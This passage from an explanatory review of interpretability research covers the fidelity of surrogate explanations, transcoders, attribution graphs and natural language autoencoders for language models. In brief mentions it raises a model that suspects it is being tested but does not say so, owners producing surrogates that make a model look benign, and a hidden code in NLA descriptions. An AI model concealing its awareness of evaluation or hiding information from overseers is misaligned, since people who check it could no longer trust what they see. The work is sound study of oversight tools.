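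They also measured fidelity by sex or race on four real datasets, covering income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Across four explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the overall average. Giving the groups more equal weight when fitting the surrogate narrowed these gaps in some settings but did not eliminate them. In a simulation, larger gaps could make decisions less accurate for some groups than for others. A model's owner can produce surrogates that make the model look benign, so it matters who builds and who checks them.

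Testing by subgroup has practical limits. With only 50 members of a group in the test data, a measured fidelity of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Balagopalan and colleagues did not test combinations such as race and sex together because the samples would have been too small. Testers can also check only the groups that the records identify, so a hospital that does not record pregnancy cannot find out whether its surrogate fails for pregnant patients.

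### Agreement when the inputs change

Even perfect agreement in every subgroup may depend on a correlation between features that happens to hold in the data. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give an example with two perfectly correlated features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The complex model outputs "yes" when $x_2$ is at least zero, and the surrogate outputs "yes" when $x_1$ is at least zero, so they agree on every input in the data. If the features become independent, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, agreement falls to 50%.

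Lakkaraju and colleagues then measured how much fidelity real surrogates lose when applied to people from a different place. They fitted explanations of a five-layer neural network on data about defendants in one American state, students in one school district or patients in one county, and tested them on people from another. The table gives fidelity in the original place and in the new one. MUSE produces sets of rules, and ROPE is their own method, here in the version that fits several local sets of rules.

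| Method | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

ROPE loses less because it does not simply minimise disagreement on the original data. It looks for the surrogate whose disagreement is smallest under the worst of a set of possible shifts:

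$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\delta}\left[\ell(g(x), f(x))\right]$$

Here $\ell$ measures disagreement, and $p_\delta$ is the original distribution of inputs after a shift of $\delta$. The set $\Delta$ contains small changes to a few features. Developers can do this before they have any data from the new place, but they have no guarantee against shifts outside $\Delta$. (In practice ROPE minimises an approximation, because the exact worst case can be too hard to compute.)

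A surrogate can also keep its fidelity while the model gets worse. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices on data from only the middle 80% of incomes. The linearity score was about 0.65 in that range and fell to 0.29 for the lowest tenth of incomes. For the highest tenth, the score was still about 0.65, but the surrogate was more accurate than the network, after being clearly less accurate in the middle range. A user who monitored only fidelity would have missed this change.

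### Simplified transformers that fail on new structures

The same problem appears when researchers simplify part of a network instead of imitating the whole. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this in small transformers. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, use components called attention heads to select which earlier parts of a text to draw on. Each head compares lists of numbers, and researchers often try to understand it by keeping only the few directions along which those numbers vary most.

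The first task was to close brackets correctly in strings such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings, then simplified the 32-dimensional attention head in the second layer. When they reduced it to four dimensions, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original nearly 100% of the time on patterns of opening and closing brackets that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original still closed brackets almost perfectly, but the simplified version often gave a different answer. Someone who studied only the simplified version would therefore have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns.

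Another simplification, which made the head attend to a single earlier position instead of spreading its attention, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original closely on both old and new patterns, but on strings nested more deeply than any in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was about 75% accurate. Matching the original on one test of new inputs therefore did not guarantee matching it on another.

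They repeated the experiment on larger, four-layer transformers that predicted the next character in computer code. These networks had trained only on Java, and the simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gap came from one attention head that helps copy words from earlier in the text. After simplification, the network agreed with the original on 75% of the characters in repeated words in Java, and on as few as 61% in another language. They found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, or in one test on a third task that combined familiar instructions in new ways.

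A likely cause is that the simplification keeps whatever varies most in the data used to fit it. A feature that varies little in ordinary text can still be essential for unusual text. Fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might help, though Friedman and colleagues note that it may still drop some important features because they are too weak. They studied only small networks and simplified one component at a time.

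Later work found a similar problem in models with billions of parameters. A circuit is a small subset of a network's connections that can perform a task with the rest disabled. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for circuits in three language models and tested each one on a variant of the same task, such as a passive instead of an active sentence. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven neither did. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of a box. A circuit found for questions about the first object preserved 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

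The inputs can also change what the model does internally. *At the Edge of Understanding* (ICML 2026) reports that unusual prompts, including ones with small typos, cause language models to use more internal concepts, many of them spurious. A surrogate fitted to ordinary prompts has no examples of this behavior. *Position* (2026) therefore proposes testing an explanation on data that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' example, this means finding inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

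### The same response to changed inputs

A tester can create such inputs by taking one applicant and changing $x_1$ but not $x_2$. If the surrogate's output changes and the model's does not, they use different features. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove a link between this test and their method of fitting. If the surrogate's average error stays below $\epsilon$ even under the worst small change to each input, then changing one feature by a permitted amount has effects on the surrogate and the model that differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average.

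Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, apply the idea to a different kind of surrogate. Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of a closed language model such as GPT-4o, so they often study an open model and hope that the findings carry over. The open model is not a readable predictor, and nobody fitted it to imitate the closed one. Chlenski and colleagues propose four measures of whether it can stand in for the closed one:

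- *Prediction fidelity* measures whether the two models' scores for "yes" over "no" rise and fall together across questions.
- *Attribution fidelity* measures whether removing the same sentence from a prompt shifts both scores in the same way.
- *Mechanistic fidelity* measures whether the removal has similar effects inside the two models.
- *Cross-level fidelity* measures whether the open model's internals predict how the closed model's score responds.

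The first two need only the probabilities that some companies provide with their models' answers. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and removed 27,516 segments one at a time. The figures are squared correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

| Models compared | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
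|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B | 0.956 | 0.826 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B and Qwen 2.5-14B | 0.795 | 0.561 |
| Median, all pairs | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Median, open with closed | 0.669 | 0.404 |

Removing single words instead of sentences lowered median attribution fidelity to 0.168. Models that gave the same answer often differed in which words supported it. Noise does not explain this, since repeated measurements of the same model agreed at 0.913 or more.

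Part of the gap comes from how the first measure works. Suppose two models both score about +3 when the answer is "yes" and about -3 when it is "no", with unrelated random variation of variance 2 around those values. Within each kind of question their scores have nothing in common, but across all questions the squared correlation is

$$\left(\frac{9}{9+2}\right)^2 \approx 0.67$$

simply because both models usually get the answer right. Comparing scores before and after a removal cancels this shared offset. When Chlenski and colleagues analysed the two kinds of question separately, the medians were 0.498 for prediction and 0.428 for attribution on "yes" questions, and 0.407 and 0.429 on "no" questions. On questions that both models answered correctly, attribution fidelity was the higher of the two. So the measures do not form a strict ladder. Two models whose scores always differed by a fixed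 amount would respond identically to every change and could still give opposite answers.

The averages also hide large differences between prompts. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where Qwen's answer had the strongest support from a single segment, it identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time. Guessing would have succeeded 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question 63%. On the other prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. An outsider can tell which kind of prompt she has from Qwen alone, so she can know when to trust it.

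*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) reports more favorable results for such stand-ins. On six tasks, explanations from Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached over 90% fidelity to explanations computed on GPT-4o. The method screens out unsuitable stand-ins before use and measures fidelity differently, so the two results do not directly conflict. Both support checking a stand-in on the task where it will be used. Chlenski and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers, and they could not include the GPT-5 or Claude families, which do not provide probabilities.

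*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of language models by whether they predict the effect of changing the prompt. It accepts the objection that such predictions may seem pointless, since anyone who can run the model can change the prompt and see the result. It replies that developers also use interpretability tools on questions where nobody can check the answer, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested but does not mention it. A tool with a good record on checkable questions deserves more trust on these, provided that the two kinds of question depend on similar factors, though how far they do is uncertain.

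### The same internal steps

Apart from the internal measures in *Surrogate Fidelity*, all the tests so far compare outputs, which cannot establish how a model reached them. For example, one program for the parity of ten bits might count the ones and check whether the total is odd, while another might flip a switch each time it reads a one. The two programs agree on every input, so they also respond identically to every change in the input. Vidal and Schiffer's born-again trees, which Vidal and Ferry review, likewise match a whole forest on every input without collecting votes as the forest does.

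*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the proxy fidelity problem. A readable stand-in for part of a network, such as a transcoder, may add features and circuits that the original lacks or omit ones it has. The review suggests treating the stand-in as a causal claim, which a researcher can test by changing a quantity in the stand-in, making the corresponding change in the network and checking whether the effects match. In the parity example, she could look for a running total in each program and add one to it, but the program with the switch has no total to change.

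Similar internals are weak evidence unless the similarity concerns something that affects the output. Chlenski and colleagues found that open models distribute their attention over a prompt in nearly the same way, with a median squared correlation of 0.904. But one model's attention barely predicted which removals from the prompt changed another model's answer, with a median of 0.002. The size of the internal change after a removal was also similar across models (0.843), but the change's alignment with the direction that separates "yes" from "no" was not (0.201).

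Tests on circuits come closer to the goal, but they can also mislead. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 means matching the full model's performance. Circuits found for each task separately scored only 0.12 and -0.17 on the other task. The combined circuit was mostly two mechanisms joined together, which could not be seen from its high scores. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) identifies the related mistake of treating one circuit that produces a behaviour as the only one, when others might produce it equally well.

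A match on a single input is even weaker evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a very small circuit can match the full model on one input while computing a quite different function. Adding connections may worsen the match on that input even as it makes the circuit more like the model overall. Checking completely that a circuit omits nothing relevant is computationally infeasible, so researchers compare outputs over many inputs instead.

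Some users do not need this last test. In experiments on synthetic tasks, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) finds that attention patterns on familiar inputs can reveal which rule a model will follow on unfamiliar ones, even when the model does not use those patterns to carry out the rule. Such patterns may be enough for someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour, but not for a rejected applicant who wants to dispute the grounds for the decision.

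## Readable substitutes for the layers of a language model

To make a surrogate follow the same internal steps as a model, researchers can replace the model one layer at a time and require each substitute to reproduce that layer's outputs. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) explains why such substitutes can diverge only so far from the original by comparing them to sorting programs: if the memory contents of two programs have to match after every step, they are probably the same program. He then gives an example in which a substitute diverges anyway.

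### How a transcoder works

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It keeps a list of numbers for each position, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. The rest of the layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes the numbers at each position separately. These neurons often seem to mix unrelated concepts, which many researchers attribute to superposition.

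A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, one of the papers that introduced the method in 2024, describes it as approximating a densely active layer with a wider layer in which few units are active. For an input $x$, it computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $a$ lists how active each unit is, and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's imitation of the MLP's output $y$. Each unit has one set of weights that determines what switches it on and another, its decoder, that determines what it adds to the output. Training uses recorded inputs and outputs of the original MLP and minimises

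$$\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert \, a_i$$

The first term measures the mismatch, and the second penalizes each active unit in proportion to its activity $a_i$ and the length of its decoder $d_i$. A higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer units active and usually makes the match worse, much as a higher penalty per leaf gives a smaller decision tree. Researchers then label the units by looking at the texts that activate them.

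*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests whether such units correspond to anything real. It builds a model in which each MLP output is the sum of a few known vectors, then checks how closely a transcoder recovers those vectors. The average similarity between a true vector and its closest match was 52.6% higher for the transcoder than for a sparse autoencoder, an older method that breaks down a layer's output without modelling how the layer computes it.

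Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose units read from one layer but can add to the output of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} \, a^{\ell'}$$

Language models often amplify the same concept in one layer after another. Separate transcoders for each layer need a new unit every time, while a cross-layer transcoder may need only one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen units, and the cross-layer version reduced it to units in layer 1. The penalty changes too:

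$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c \, \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert \, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $d_i^{\ell}$ now joins all of a unit's decoders end to end, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function rises quickly and then levels off at 1, so every clearly active unit costs about the same, and the penalty roughly counts them.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million units, with an average of 88 active per token, and its outputs were off by about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million units, with an average of 235 active per token, and its outputs were off by 21.7%.

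### Two kinds of replacement model

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder and keeping the original attention heads gives a full replacement model. It runs by itself, so anyone can compare its next word with the original's. But each substitute receives numbers that earlier substitutes have slightly distorted. It was not trained on such inputs, so errors can build up from layer to layer.

A local replacement model works for one prompt only. Researchers run the original on that prompt, record where each attention head attended, and hold those patterns fixed, along with some scaling factors. At each layer they then add back whatever the transcoder missed:

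$$y^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + \varepsilon^{\ell}$$

The error terms $\varepsilon^{\ell}$ make the local model's output match the original's exactly. They would do so even if the transcoder always output zero, because they would then supply everything, so an exact match is no evidence that the labelled units explain the answer. It is more useful to measure how much of the computation runs through those units and how much through the error terms, which have no labels.

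With attention fixed, the direct effect of one unit on a later one is a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier unit and $w_{s \to t}$ the weight of the connection. The total input to a unit is the sum of these effects. Drawing them all as arrows gives an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active units, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output. It typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar units by hand.

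Holding attention fixed simplifies the arithmetic but can remove the most interesting step. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku answers "Sally", and its graph traces that answer to the earlier "Sally". The graph does not show why the model attended to that word. Simpler models do so because "Aunt" came just before it. Unusual prompts cause a different problem. When someone asked for password-stealing software in scrambled capitals, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to those words.

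### Why 50% and 98% are not rival scores

Ameisen and colleagues report that their best full replacement of the research model had the same most likely next token as the original in about 50% of cases. They sampled tokens at random from general text and kept only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the many tokens that are easy for any language model.

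Two papers from 2026 report much higher agreement. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study how Qwen-3 models select what an AI assistant should remember. Their replacement models agreed with the originals on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts. They used 50 prompts for each of three tasks, so the highest figure corresponds to two disagreements in 150. They compared only one token per prompt, the one right after a fixed opening. In one task, the model had to fill that position with one of four commands: add, update, delete or none. They presumably left out error terms, which would have made agreement 100% by construction, but they do not say so where they report the figures.

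In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) measured agreement over five million tokens, a much larger test, but their transcoders imitated less of the model. They compared a language model for mathematics with a version that developers had trained further to reason at length. The transcoders imitated only the changes that this training made to the MLPs. Hu, Ward and colleagues added them to a hybrid that had the earlier model's MLPs and the reasoning model's attention heads. With the transcoders, the hybrid agreed with the reasoning model on 86.4% to 90.8% of tokens, but it already agreed on 71.5% without them.

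| Work | What the transcoders replaced | Where agreement was measured | Same top next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | All MLPs of an 18-layer model | General text, without easy tokens | about 50% |
| Mao and colleagues | All MLPs of four Qwen-3 models | One token after a fixed opening | 97.3–98.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | Only what further training changed | All tokens in the reasoning model's own text | 86.4–90.8% |

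The choice of tokens alone can make a large difference to how often a replacement model agrees with the original. Suppose the two agree on 99% of easy tokens and 50% of hard ones. If 70% of the tokens in a text are easy, they agree on 84% of the whole text. The 2026 transcoders may also be better than the 2025 ones, but we can't tell from their figures because the original models, the replaced parts and the tokens all differ.

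Some papers report a "replacement score", which measures how much of the influence in an attribution graph passes through labelled units instead of error terms. The score is easy to confuse with agreement, which is the share of matching words. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.617 with a new training method on 100 prompts.

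### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have first identified Texas as the state, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin from a similar sentence.

The attribution graph contained two routes to "Austin". In the first, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, and units for the word "capital" activated units that promote the name of a capital. The Texas units and the capital-name units together promoted "Austin". The second route ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

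These findings describe the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on Haiku itself. They ran Haiku on the same prompt, changed the activity of a group of units, and added the resulting difference to the outputs of Haiku's own layers. Suppressing the Dallas units weakened the Texas units but barely affected those that promote a capital, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the units that promote a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

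Then they ran a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, and noted which units stood for California. They returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas units and activated the California ones. The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", but the model answered "Sacramento".

### What an intervention adds

The model could reach the answer "Austin" by either route. But if it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, it would be much harder to explain why changing the state switches the answer to "Sacramento", the capital of the new state. The intervention therefore supports a claim about the original model's intermediate steps, which agreement on outputs cannot do. It does not show that the route through Texas is the only one, and the graph suggests that it is not.

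Some results of such an experiment are less informative than they look. Suppose a graph shows that unit A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. The researchers hold attention fixed and set the outputs of the layers where they intervene, so suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, whatever the original model does. The later effects, on C and on the word, are the informative ones. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which kept them from adjusting the groups to fit the results.

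Researchers also often have to push units to a negative multiple of their normal activity to change the answer, and they usually report the range of layers where the effect is largest. The results are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. An arithmetic example shows how rough the predictions can be. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the units for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as expected if it kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the units for a final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a final 2.

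The researchers also tested the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts, switching off each unit in turn and comparing the effect on later units with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. In another test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The largest transcoders matched the original's next token best but responded to some of these changes slightly less faithfully than smaller ones, so better agreement on outputs does not guarantee better mechanistic faithfulness.

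Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas case is one of these successes, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample.

### A memorised data point

Olah's example of an unfaithful transcoder starts from a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

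One neuron handles positive values and another handles negative ones. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these two units for each number. He then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra unit that responds to $p$ and adds

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda \, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and adds the result to the first three outputs. At $p$ this is $3 - 2 = 1$, which is correct for all three. The ordinary units had shifted so that they stayed off at $p$, and one active unit did the work of three. The sparsity penalty rewards this saving every time $p$ comes up in training. But the original network treats $p$ like any other input,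 so the extra unit describes a memory that the original does not have.

The difference becomes visible when the input changes slightly. If $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.9, the original's first output falls to 0.9 and the other two stay at 1. With the memorised unit, all three fall to 0.9. The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input, records this. For the first three numbers, at $p$, the tables are

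$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The outputs at $p$ are identical, but six of the nine slopes are wrong. Olah therefore proposes Jacobian matching, which adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training objective. Computing whole tables for a large layer would be extremely expensive, so his method compares the effect of a small step in a random direction $v$:

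$$\mathbb{E}_v \, \lVert J_{\text{original}}\, v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\, v \rVert^2$$

On average this gives the same penalty, up to a constant factor. In the toy network it removed the memorised unit, although some of the remaining units were still slightly off.

Olah presents these results as very preliminary and points out two difficulties. A transcoder could reduce the penalty by using units that have large weights but are barely active, which would correct the slopes without recovering the mechanism. If a real layer stores its concepts in superposition, its Jacobian will also contain many small slopes that are side effects of superposition, and a transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would copy them too.

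Other researchers have started using Jacobians to measure faithfulness in real models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares the Jacobians of transcoders for Google's Gemma with those of the original layers. It also includes a simpler substitute that keeps only the few most active of the original neurons. According to its subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If that is right, it supports Cammarata's argument that neurons are more readable than most researchers had assumed, and raises the question of how much a transcoder adds.

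### A circuit with a missing step

A cross-layer transcoder can go wrong in another way, because its units may write to later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or -1 for false, which gives 16 cases. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew the correct explanation. The first layer works out the two XORs with four neurons,

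$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and the second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For the input (1, -1, 1, -1), $e$ and $g$ are both 1, so $i$ is 1 and the answer is yes. For (1, -1, 1, 1), only $e$ is 1, so $i$ is 0.

With enough units and a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced all 16 cases without activating any units in its second layer. Its first layer had eight working units. Four of them activated for the four input combinations where the answer is yes, and output both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false. The transcoder had become a lookup table, so a graph based on it would show the inputs directly causing the answer. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network kept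 the second step.

The penalty explains why. Take the input (1, -1, 1, -1), and suppose every active unit has an activity of 1. A faithful transcoder could use one unit to write $e$ and $g$, with a decoder of length $\sqrt{2}$, and a second-layer unit of length 1 to write $i$. The shortcut uses one unit that writes all three. Without the tanh, the costs are

$$\sqrt{2} + 1 \approx 2.41 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

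so the shortcut is cheaper. The tanh widens the relative gap, because once it levels off the comparison is simply two units against one. Once a unit is active, letting it write to another layer costs almost nothing.

Commenters on an online account of the work questioned whether this matters. One suggested trying inputs other than 1 and -1, arguing that an unfaithful explanation is a problem only if it makes wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Such a test might not reveal the shortcut's error. Suppose the four "yes" units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ and its three counterparts with the signs of $a-b$ or $c-d$ reversed. Their sum equals $i$ for every input between -1 and 1, including fractions. The two differ only outside that range, for instance at $a = 2$, $b = -1$, $c = d = 0$, where the network gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0.

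The commenter is right that the shortcut is good enough for someone who only wants to predict outputs within the normal range. But it no longer matches the network when someone intervenes. If a researcher erases $e$ between the layers on the input (1, -1, 1, -1), the network's answer drops from 1 to 0, while the shortcut's answer stays at 1 because it never depended on $e$. Anyone using the graph to find out whether a model works through intermediate steps or only looks up answers would reach the wrong conclusion.

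### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real language model, so the evidence from such models is indirect, and the researchers call it preliminary. They trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. If the penalty encourages shortcuts, the cross-layer transcoder should have more active units in early layers. Its first layer often had more than three times as many as later layers, while the per-layer transcoder had similar numbers throughout.

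They found the same pattern in attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all of the contribution to the answer came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs it built up steadily with depth. However, the two Gemma transcoders came from different developers, so some of this contrast may be due to differences in training.

The two graphs can also support conflicting explanations of the same answer. The MIT licence, a standard text for sharing software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma predicts the last of these words, "sell", with near certainty. In the cross-layer graph, this looks like pure memorisation, because early units for particular words lead almost directly to the answer. But the per-layer graph includes units that respond to lists of present-tense verbs in general, and others that promote forms of "sell".

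On new text, the verb units were active in 11 of 20 prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 prompts without them. Suppressing them changed Gemma's answer from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. This is reasonable evidence that Gemma uses something like these units, which had no counterpart in the cross-layer graph. It does not prove that the rest of the per-layer graph is right, and the researchers accept that some of the intermediate steps may be artefacts of the per-layer transcoder.

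Another commenter thought that the licence case might show only that one transcoder had missed one unit. The researchers answered that the penalty encourages such misses. To fix this, they proposed penalising each layer's decoder separately. In the XOR example without the tanh, this would raise the shortcut's penalty from 1.73 to 2.41, the same as the faithful version's. Training would still not favour the faithful version, and with the tanh the shortcut's penalty would remain lower. A third commenter had already tried separate penalties on a Qwen 3 model and saw little change in how the active units were spread across its layers.

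## Describing a model's internal states in English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. One turns an activation into a few sentences of English, and the other turns those sentences back into an activation. Unlike a transcoder, an NLA has no units that researchers must label after training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models: Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

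### From an activation to English and back

The model under study, called the target, stays fixed. Researchers run it on some text and record its activation $h$ at one position in one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The verbaliser is a copy of the target that reads a fixed prompt asking for a description of a list of numbers. A language model first converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers, and the researchers replace one token's list with a rescaled copy of $h$. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, $z$.

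The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ without seeing $h$ or the original text, and a learned final step converts its last activation into an estimate $\hat{h}$. Training tries to minimise the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the original:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

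The reconstructor learns through small adjustments that reduce this error. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser by making a description more likely if it led to a good reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction quality by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is the $R^2$ measure used for surrogates, applied here to activations. FVE is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation, so guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the typical (root-mean-square) error is still about 55% of the error from always guessing the average.

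The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related to the activation's content. An untrained verbaliser also produces nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 text snippets cut off at random points and asked it to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the summaries. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

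A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned from the summaries. In simplified form, its objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the verbaliser's current set of probabilities for the next word, $\pi_0$ is the set it had after the warm start, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. A code that only the reconstructor could decode would use words that were very unlikely after the warm start, so it would incur a large penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary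 meaning of the words.

### A rhyme, a wrong language and a planted objective

A low loss cannot establish that a description is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings by other means. In one case they gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus's second line ended with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already contained a plan for that rhyme. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results, $\Delta$, to the target's own activation:

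$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

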